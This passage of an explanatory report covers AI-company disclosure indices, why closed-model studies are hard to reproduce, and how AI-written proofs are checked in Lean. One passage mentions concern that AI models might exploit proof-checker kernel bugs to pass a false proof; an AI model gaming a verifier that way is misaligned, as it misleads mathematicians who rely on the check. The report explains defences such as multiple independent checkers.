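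The transparency index gave DeepSeek only 32 points out of 100, partly because many of the index's questions cover other topics, such as how a company monitors its model after release. On the data itself, Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek credit only for stating the amount. Peer review of one paper did not make the company's other reports more open. Islam and Zaman scored DeepSeek's successive models on 24 questions about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The first three models scored 6 points each, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3.

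### Measuring how much companies disclose

One way to measure disclosure is to count scientific papers. In July 2026, Ioannidis and colleagues posted a preprint (a paper not yet peer reviewed) on bioRxiv that covered all 317 AI companies that were "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, at some point between 1998 and 2025. They counted a paper or preprint if its first or corresponding author was from the company, which usually means the company led the work.

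More than half of 317 AI startups had never led a research paper or preprint, according to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), an article in the newspaper China Science Daily. Together, the companies had led 2,077 papers and preprints, and they accounted for about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025. The top 5% of companies received more than 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees, only eight had led five or more papers. In 2015, Ioannidis had drawn attention to the lack of published research from Theranos, a blood-testing company that later turned out to be a fraud. He asked how anyone could know that the AI companies' claims were true without published research.

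Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, objected that AI companies often publish in other ways. Peer review can take months or years, so they put out blog posts and technical reports, sometimes with code or data, which the study did not count. Ghosh thinks that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to verify its work. This is a good objection to using the count as a measure of openness, because a company that releases its weights with a blog post scores lower than one that leads a single paper and shares nothing else. The count still shows how rarely these companies submit their work for review by people they did not choose.

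The transparency index avoids this problem because it counts information wherever a company publishes it. For the 2025 edition, the team asked 23 companies for a report on their flagship models. Seven agreed, and the team compiled reports on six others from public sources, with help from an AI agent that searched for information they had missed. Two people independently scored each company on each question and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or publish more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

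Even so, the final average was only about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. A middle group that included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek averaged 36. Companies scored lowest on the 34 questions about the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three points on these questions, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none.

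The average had been 58 in 2024, but Wan and colleagues made the questions harder and left only nine of the 100 unchanged, so the drop does not show how much more secretive companies became. Other signs of a decline in transparency are clearer. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

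Islam and Zaman used the same questions for every model, so their comparisons over time are easier to interpret. They looked at 41 models or groups of models whose weights are public. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose 6 times and stayed the same 7 times. Llama's score fell from 10 to 6, then rose to 8. Meta's report on the first Llama named the sources of its training text and the share from each, but its reports on later versions did not. The scoring was strict, so some zeros were for information that a company had partly published.

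A company can release a model's weights without explaining how it made them. The 27 open-weight entries averaged about 5 points out of 24, compared with 16 for the 14 fully open ones. Part of this gap follows from the definition of a fully open model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full information about training data that the Open Source Initiative requires to call a model open source.

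Companies score higher when the questions are closer to what the law requires. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests of language models for the German public sector, includes 21 questions based on the documentation rules in the EU's AI Act. The 39 models tested averaged 64%. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed to comply with the Act, scored highest, with 38 of 42 points. But the Act lets companies give some of the most useful details, such as the architecture and the computing power, to regulators without publishing them.

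These scores are all for models that the public can use in some form. The index rates each company on its flagship product, so a company could get a perfect score without publishing anything about the internal model behind its latest discovery.

### The commercial case for secrecy

The simplest commercial reason for secrecy is that a rival could copy what a company publishes. Companies spend heavily on failed experiments before they find a training recipe that works, and a competitor who reads the recipe can avoid most of that spending. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies also see their computing power as a competitive advantage and so prefer not to reveal how much they use.

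Drug companies face a similar problem, but patents protect them much better. A patent gives an inventor about 20 years of exclusive rights in return for publishing how the invention works. A drug company can patent the molecule itself. Anyone who wants to sell a copy has to tell regulators exactly what is in it, so the company will find out and can sue. It can therefore publish its trial results without losing its exclusive rights to the drug.

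A training technique is much harder to protect with a patent. Competitors would use it inside their own data centres, and their finished models may show no sign of it. They can often change the technique just enough to avoid the patent, and courts in many countries will not uphold patents on purely mathematical methods. A patent can also take years to obtain, and the field may have moved on by then. A trade secret avoids these problems, but it lasts only as long as the company does not disclose the technique.

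Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, said in 许's article that AI companies often gain little from disclosing technical advances. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta gave the example of Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design that nearly all of today's large language models use. Google patented parts of the design, but nobody pays Google to use it.

Companies also have legal reasons to say less. Authors and publishers have sued several of them for training on copyrighted work, and a detailed list of training data would help future plaintiffs. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Publishing a model's risks can also give evidence to customers who later sue over harm. This may be one reason only 4 of the 13 companies in the index tested for risks before release and reported the results at launch.

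Wan and colleagues reply that these pressures apply to every company, yet IBM earned all 34 points on data, computing power and the other resources behind its model. They conclude that secrecy is largely a choice. IBM's example is weaker than it looks, because the company sells mainly to businesses, which may value knowing where a model's data came from, and it put the total cost of its 8-billion-weight Granite model at about $10 million. A company that has spent far more on a leading model has more to lose by explaining how it did it. DeepSeek is a better counterexample because R1 competed seriously with the leading American models when it came out, and the company published both the weights and the main training technique, though it kept its data secret.

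The comparison with drugs also has limits, because a company may see no reason to publish even when patents make it safer. In an earlier study of health-care unicorns, Ioannidis and colleagues found little influential research even where patents were available. MedCity News reported that only 34 of the 425 papers from companies that were still unicorns were highly cited. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers also argued that showing data confidentially to investors or regulators cannot replace open scrutiny by other scientists.

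In 2003, a committee of the US National Research Council offered companies a choice between keeping their secrets and receiving scientific credit. Many scientists object to companies keeping their secrets and taking the credit too. In *AI companies have hijacked academic norms* (2026), Yates, an independent physics researcher, accuses AI companies of using scientific publications to generate excitement before they sell shares to the public.

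Companies also have a much stronger commercial reason to withhold some items than others. A rival could save a lot of money by reading a full account of the training data and method. It would gain far less from the code that scores a published test, or from the number of problems a model tried and failed to solve. When OpenAI disclosed that number in October, it revealed almost nothing about how to build such a model.

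## Repeating a study that used a closed language model

A closed model is easier to check than an unreleased one because anyone with an account can send it prompts. Researchers in many fields now use such models for tasks such as translating code or sorting survey answers into categories. Someone repeating one of these studies can send the same prompts to the same service, but the answers will often differ, and the company may have withdrawn the original model.

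### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it produces a score for every token it knows, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum in the denominator covers all the tokens. T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

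Suppose the text so far is "Prices have", and only three words can follow.

| Next word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| risen | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| fallen | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| stabilised | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

At a temperature of 1, two runs would pick the same word about 51% of the time. They would match on ten such choices in a row about once in 800 attempts. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "risen" approaches 100%, so in practice a temperature of zero means always picking the token with the highest score.

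Researchers who want repeatable answers therefore often set the temperature to zero, but some companies no longer let them. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, in October 2026 the company removed the setting from the latest version of its API, the interface other programs use to access its models. In older versions of the API, its newer models reject any temperature other than the default.

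Even at a temperature of zero, the answers can vary because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer will typically calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A company's servers process requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The differences are tiny, but if two tokens have nearly equal scores, they can change which one the model chooses, and the model then continues from a different text.

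Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how often this happens. The company gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

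The company then rewrote the calculations so that they added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix made the model slower, and in a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a free program for running language models, built on this work. Only the company that runs a closed model can add such a fix to it.

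*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that answers also changed with the number and type of chips the model ran on. The effect was largest for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, because a small difference early in the chain can change the rest of it.

### Changes that users cannot see

The company behind a closed model typically adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. It may also add filters, web search, a memory of earlier conversations or tools such as a calculator. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) notes that most chat services keep their system prompts secret, and that Anthropic is one of the few companies to publish any part of theirs. Small changes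 to a prompt can greatly change the answers, so a company can change a study's results by editing a system prompt that the researchers have never seen.

Companies also update the models. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, in which scores differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that the test had originally used only prime numbers, so a model that switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime" would seem to have lost an ability it never had. The update still changed the results of anyone using the model for this task.

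To find out how often such changes happen, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer particular models. Every hour for more than four months, a program asked each endpoint for a single token and recorded the probabilities. The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. When they asked about earlier suspected changes, two of the companies, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they could not share details.

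In 34 of the 37 cases, the model was open-weight, so choosing an open-weight model isn't enough if a company runs it. The researcher also needs to keep and run a copy of the weights. The count doesn't show that open-weight models change more often, because it depends on how many of the endpoints offered them.

Some changes in a closed model's answers are accidental. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that ran the models, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The bugs were intermittent, so a study from those weeks could have mixed normal answers with degraded ones.

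Outsiders can now detect many changes to a closed model cheaply. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts to which a model gives two different answers about equally often. Even a tiny change in the model can upset this balance, so a program can check for changes by repeatedly sending these prompts and counting the answers. In tests, this cost a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that relies only on the model's answers. However, detecting a change does not show what the company changed or bring back the earlier version. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that, after such a change, a company's published safety tests may describe a different system from the one its customers are using.

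### When a company retires a model

On a Monday in March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing code, that Thursday. (OpenAI later reused the name for its coding tool.) AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, which was probably an undercount. OpenAI suggested that users switch to GPT-3.5, but if researchers had repeated a study with GPT-3.5 and got a different result, they could not have told from that result whether the original paper was wrong or the models were different. After complaints, OpenAI said researchers could apply to keep using Codex for a limited time.

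Companies now give more notice before withdrawing a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for most models and three months for specialised ones, but warns that it may withdraw preview versions with as little as two weeks' notice. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for models it has released to the public.

The models themselves still don't last long. OpenAI plans to shut down its 7 August 2025 version of GPT-5 after 16 months, on 11 December 2026. Anthropic retired its 5 August 2025 version of Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year later. At that pace, a model can become unavailable while a paper that used it is still in peer review.

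Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access when it retires a model. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again eventually. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its website, and to others on request. The company has not promised to do the same for every model, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it keeps running. Outside researchers cannot use the preserved weights until the company gives them access to the model, but preserving the weights makes a later check possible.

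### What happened when researchers tried

The best evidence on how well such studies hold up comes from software engineering, where researchers began using language models early. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two major conferences in 2024. Sixty-nine used OpenAI's models, but only 18 of those seemed to come with usable code and data, and the team could get only five of the 18 to run. They repeated each of the five up to 30 times, or until they had spent $500.

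The team partly reproduced two of the five studies and could not reproduce the other three. In one study, GPT-4 had correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages, but in 15 reruns the figure never exceeded 56%. The original paper had not given the exact version of GPT-4, so the team had to guess which one to use. In another study, a new way of writing prompts had helped GPT-3.5 summarise code. In the reruns, it still helped slightly with Java but did worse than the ordinary method with Python and PHP.

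Most of the obstacles had little to do with AI. Among the 18 papers that had seemed usable, the most common problems were missing files and unspecified versions of other software, each of which affected six papers. Retired models, the only obstacle specific to commercial models, affected five. Angermeir and colleagues did not ask for the original researchers' help, which might have made some of the studies reproducible. Sixteen papers had passed a check by the conference and received an ACM badge for reusable materials, but about a year later eight of them had incomplete files, code that did not run or inadequate instructions.

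Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, covered far more papers but did not rerun the studies. They combined 394 papers from an earlier review of the field with 246 newer ones from three leading conferences, for a total of 640 published between 2020 and 2025. Two of the researchers checked the papers and any linked files by hand for seven kinds of problem.

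| Problem | Typical example | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Access and legal | No licence for the code, or reliance on a company's API | 35.9% |
| Code | Missing scripts or a dead link | 35.5% |
| Versions | "Latest model", with no version or date | 32.2% |
| Software environment | No list of the other programs needed | 21.1% |
| Model | Missing prompts or temperature settings | 9.2% |
| Data | A dataset that others cannot get | 8.0% |
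| Documentation | No instructions | 3.6% |
| None of these | | 13.3% |

The figure of 59 papers with model problems looks too low, because Siddiq and colleagues also report that 199 papers did not give their exact prompts, which should count as a model problem under their own definition. Some of the 640 papers also used open-weight models, so the table does not describe only closed models.

Code problems fell from 44% of papers in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Version problems rose from 12.5% in 2022 to 41% in 2025. The newer papers came only from leading conferences, while the older ones also included preprints and work from smaller venues. Leading conferences tend to have stricter rules, so the mix of papers probably doesn't explain the rise in version problems. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the rise partly to the use of companies' APIs.

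### Which questions a closed model can answer

Whether any of this undermines a study depends on what the study is meant to show. Michaelov and colleagues asked whether a closed model was good enough for each of the main uses of language models in research.

| Aim of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do something at all | Yes | Yes |
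| Produce a solution that others can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves or performs | Only in principle | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain a model's behaviour from its outputs | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings | No | Sometimes; may also need the training data or code |

The first two aims don't depend on running the model again. If a closed model writes a correct proof, the proof stays correct after the company retires the model. Measuring performance is harder because a score is useful only if it helps predict how the same model will do next time, and users of a closed model can't be sure it hasn't changed.

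If one company's chatbot beats another's at arithmetic, it may have a better language model, or it may have a calculator. Users see only the combined system, so they can't tell which model did better.

To explain a model's behaviour, researchers often need information that the company doesn't provide. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something else. A researcher can test a model's grasp of the physical world by checking whether it assigns a higher probability to "leaves" than to "water" as the filling. A chatbot's written answer shows only the word it picked. Asking the chatbot for its probabilities doesn't solve this, because a model cannot read them directly and the numbers it writes may be wrong.

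"Only in principle" means that a company could fix the problem if it wanted to. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that let users choose an exact version, promised to keep it available for long enough and gave them good reason to trust that promise. The dated versions that companies already offer are enough for many short-term checks, but this more demanding standard is fair for a scientific paper because other researchers may want to test a result years later.

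Michaelov and colleagues also accept that some studies should use closed models. Someone studying how ChatGPT affects its users has to study ChatGPT, including its hidden instructions and filters.

### The same words or the same finding

Few studies need a model to repeat its exact words. A paper that reports a dangerous answer from a chatbot needs good evidence that the chatbot gave it once, such as a complete log. Later runs can show how often the chatbot gives that answer, but a different answer the next day does not disprove the report. Exact repetition is more useful to engineers, who can use it to trace a fault or confirm that a software change has not affected the answers.

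Most studies instead make a statistical claim, for example that a model finds 70% of the bugs in a set of programs. To repeat this, another team has to run the test many times and see whether the original figure falls within the normal range of their results. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends the same approach for social scientists who use language models to label texts, because they need many runs to see whether the labels settle around a stable average.

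The normal range of results can be wide. One of the studies that Angermeir and colleagues reran used GPT-3.5 to look for security flaws in code. Over 30 runs with the same settings, the model's accuracy stayed between 50% and 54%, but its precision (the share of its warnings that were correct) ranged from 50% to 82%. A paper that reported precision from only one run could have given almost any figure in that range.

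Chance cannot explain all the failures. Angermeir and colleagues repeated a study of GPT-3.5 and search patterns in text, and compared 26 of the original figures with the range that contained 95% of their own results. If the results had differed only by chance, one or two figures should have fallen outside that range, but 21 did. The team had used a later version of the model because the original code did not specify the June 2023 version named in the paper. They also had to rebuild the missing evaluation code. Either change could have caused the difference.

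Running a test more often reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of an update. If the results vary by σ_run from one run to the next and by σ_version from one version to the next, the typical error in an average of n runs on one version is

√(σ_run² / n + σ_version²).

Suppose the standard deviation is 3 percentage points between runs of the same version (σ_run) and 5 between versions (σ_version). The typical error is 5.8 points with one run and still just over 5 with 30, because every run used the same version. Only σ_run matters for a claim about one dated version, but researchers need to test several versions to support a broader claim about what "GPT" can do.

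### How well the usual remedies work

The easiest remedy is to name the exact dated version of the model, along with the prompt, the settings and the date of the test. OpenAI says it does not change dated versions in ways that affect their answers. Angermeir and colleagues wanted to test this claim but couldn't, because too few of the studies had specified a version. These details also become much less useful once the company retires the model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that knowing the version and the prompt may not be enough to recover old outputs.

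Repeated runs are also worth the money in most cases. Four of the five studies that Angermeir and colleagues reran cost about $30 to $40 each for 30 runs. Spreading the runs over several months can reveal a model update that a single afternoon of testing would miss.

Siddiq and colleagues recommend that every study of a closed model also include at least one open-weight model. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) took this approach, testing open-weight Qwen models on local hardware alongside Google's closed Gemini Flash. With a fixed computer set-up and a temperature of zero, others should be able to repeat the Qwen results exactly. But if the closed model scores 90% and the open one 70%, others may be able to repeat only the 70% result. The comparison is most useful for general claims. If a way of writing prompts helps both models, the finding no longer depends on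 a model that may disappear.

The remaining remedy is to publish all the model's outputs, including the failures. Other researchers can then rescore them and redo the statistics long after the model becomes unavailable. They could not tell from the outputs whether someone had altered them or left out bad runs, or how the model would have answered a new question. But only this remedy gives outsiders something to check when they have never been able to run the model.

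## Checking proofs and other results without the model that produced them

Readers can check a published proof without access to the model that wrote it. But experts can take months or years to read a long proof, so AI companies increasingly publish a second version that a computer can check.

### How Lean checks a proof

In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. A panel of referees checked it for about four years but could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to write the whole argument as a formal proof that a computer could check, in which every step follows explicitly from the basic rules of logic. This took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

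Leo de Moura began developing Lean at Microsoft in 2013, and it is now the most popular program of this kind among mathematicians. Here is a complete Lean proof that any whole number added to itself gives an even number:

```
def IsEven (m : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, m = 2 * k

theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : IsEven (n + n) :=
  ⟨n, (Nat.two_mul n).symm⟩
```

The first line defines m as even if there is some k for which m = 2 × k. The line that starts with "theorem" is the formal statement that n + n is even for every n. The last line is the proof, which gives n as the value of k and a reason why n + n = 2 × n. Lean's library contains a proof that 2 × n = n + n, and ".symm" swaps the two sides.

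Lean turns each proof into a proof object, a long expression that contains every logical step. A program called the kernel works out what the object proves and compares this with the formal statement. If someone changed the value of k from n to n + 1, the two would no longer match and the kernel would reject the proof. Lean (2026) describes the kernel as the small part of the system that users have to trust.

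Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library written by more than 700 people. According to Hales, it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. A new proof can use any of these without further work.

Until recently, people had to translate proofs into Lean by hand, but AI models can now do most of this. On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. Claude's version has 13 million lines, while Andrew Wiles's original proof, from 1995, was 129 pages long.

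### What people still have to judge

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard poses four questions about Lean code written by AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them: whether the formal statement matches the theorem in words, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Computers can do nearly all the work on the last three, but someone who understands the mathematics has to answer the first.

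Buzzard's example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. It looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the definition of "even" above required only that m = k for some k, every number would count as even, and Lean would accept a proof that all numbers are even.

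Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. Mathlib lacks many of the definitions that advanced mathematics needs, so whoever writes a formal proof has to supply them. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of symmetry. The definitions take up about 5,600 lines of its code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

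He thought the best evidence that Axiom had stated the theorem correctly was that the code proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence against many errors. For example, leaving a group off the list would make the theorem false, and so impossible to prove. The proof is much weaker evidence against an error that makes the theorem easier to prove.

Readers also have to find out what the proof assumes. Lean lets an author declare any statement to be an axiom, which the kernel then accepts without proof. It also has a placeholder, "sorry", for steps the author has not proved yet. Nearly all mathematics in Lean uses the same three standard axioms, and a single command lists every axiom behind a theorem. An extra axiom may be legitimate, such as one that stands for a well-known theorem nobody has formalised. But in a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) warned that each one "makes the proof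 twice as hard to trust".

A long file can contain subtler tricks, such as redefining a symbol so that the final theorem only looks like the famous one. Lean has an official tool for this problem, Comparator. A reader supplies the correct statement in a separate file, along with a list of permitted axioms, and Comparator checks whether the submitted code proves that exact statement using only those axioms.

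The kernel may also contain a bug that lets a false proof through. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people had found very few such bugs until 2026. Then AI models became good at finding them, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of writing the proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen a model do this unless someone had asked it to. The standard protection is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people, because they are unlikely to share a bug. A public site now tracks 36 such checkers.

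Checking very large proofs also requires large computers. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### The results that AI companies released in 2026

In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points, for example, can form at most five such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. Because this is a claim about growth, OpenAI's counterexample had to be an infinite family of arrangements, with a proof that they contain more pairs than the conjecture allows. Human mathematicians wrote a companion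 paper to the result. Readers can also check the disproof by computer, using a formal version in *Erdos90*, a repository by the GitHub user plby.

On 1 August, OpenAI released ten results from Astra, a model it had not yet released, along with a 249-page manuscript and a Lean proof of each result. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files did not use "sorry", which marks a step as unfinished. A reader still had to check the axioms and the ten formal statements, but this is far less work than following 249 pages of proofs in ten areas.

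The same month, Anthropic described an unreleased Claude model's result about the Riemann zeta function. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work, while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version that passed Comparator. Outsiders could check the Lean version more easily than the rest of this review.

OpenAI's solution of 8 September concerned a Navier–Stokes problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The model constructed an outside force that, according to the equations, makes the speed of a fluid infinite after a finite time. Thakker (2026) reports in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, a post on a training company's blog, that the Lean version of the proof took 17 hours. An older rule of thumb allowed 40 hours to formalize one page of a textbook.

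The main dispute over correctness was about which problem to solve. Most experts had been trying to make the equations break down without any outside force, but Charles Fefferman's official statement from 2000 includes an option that allows one. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that OpenAI clearly solved the official problem. Ten days after the announcement, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method could not work without a contrived force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said that the most important problem was still unsolved. No proof checker could have settled this disagreement, because both sides accepted that the theorem answered the official question.

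*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a solution to the version without the force on 20 November. According to Torres, the mathematician Terence Tao called their proof readable but incomplete that day.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that some intermediate results in OpenAI's Lean proof also differ from those in its written proof. The written proof claims that m + 4 derivatives of one function are enough to control m derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5, because it adds up a different series. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

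Bastounis and colleagues give a simpler example of how this can happen. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a short proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The supplied proof factorised the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, where the original expression gives 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither factor is negative when x ≥ −1. The model used the correct factorisation and returned a valid Lean proof. The Lean check confirmed that the theorem was true but did not test the supplied proof, which was still wrong.

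Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error. The Lean proof succeeded with the weaker estimate, so the main theorem does not depend on the stronger one. A mathematician who wants to use the m + 4 estimate in other work would still have to check the written argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, but experts can still compare one paper with its Lean version, as they did themselves.

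On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI said the model had fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI shared Lean versions of many of the proofs and promised to add more as it obtained them. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a warning in the repository's notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

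Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. Buzzard wrote on Xena that the three withdrawn papers had a sign error and that none had come with Lean code.

In November, Buzzard estimated that about 45% of the papers had at least some Lean code. But of the 290 results with code, he counted about 38 where the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, though a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that a computer had checked the main result.

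The strength of the evidence therefore varies a lot within the release. One of its most important papers proves that the Riemann zeta function never equals zero when the real part of its input is above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. Leech and colleagues thought this statement was unlikely to be misleading, and somebody outside OpenAI had already repeated the check. Another paper, 62 pages on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed at the time. An error in either could invalidate it.

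More than a month after the release, nobody had systematically applied Buzzard's tests to the Lean code, because the model had produced statements faster than people could read them. Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

**The Riemann hypothesis.** On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and experts paid it far more attention. The zeta function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. If true, this would tightly limit how irregularly the primes are spaced. Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper.

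The formal statement, by contrast, was short and already part of Mathlib. In ordinary notation, for every complex number s:

if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, … and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The usual zeta function has no finite value at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there. The condition s ≠ 1, which may look like a loophole, excludes that point from the statement. Specialists in number theory and Lean had vetted the definition before anyone had a proof.

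Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the code and published a log of every test. By the evening of 20 November, his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors and that the proof used only the three standard axioms. An independent checker called nanoda accepted the whole proof in just under 28 minutes on a machine that could run 80 tasks at once. Another checker, con-leche, took three and a quarter minutes on a machine that could run 64.

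Breitner had only recently written con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. That proof assumes, as most mathematicians do, that ordinary set theory is consistent.

The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled it, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers had accepted it. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

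Sutherland used Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, to run the tests, but also published the exported proof and instructions for repeating the checks. A sceptic can therefore run con-leche on the proof without any AI, in a few minutes on a computer with about 50 gigabytes of memory.

### Which results are easiest to check

The Riemann hypothesis was unusually well suited to a computer check because its statement was short, famous and already in the library. The table ranks four kinds of result by how completely an outsider can check them without the model.

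| Kind of result | What an outsider has to do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit counterexample | Put the numbers in and calculate | Very little |
| Formal proof | Run the checkers, then read the statement and the axioms | The statement may differ from the problem people had in mind |
| Informal proof | Follow every step | Experts can miss an error |
| Laboratory finding | Repeat the experiment | Chance, missing details or different materials |

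A single calculation could settle the Jacobian conjecture, for example. The conjecture concerns maps that use only polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first one.

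For example, take the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Its determinant is

1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1,

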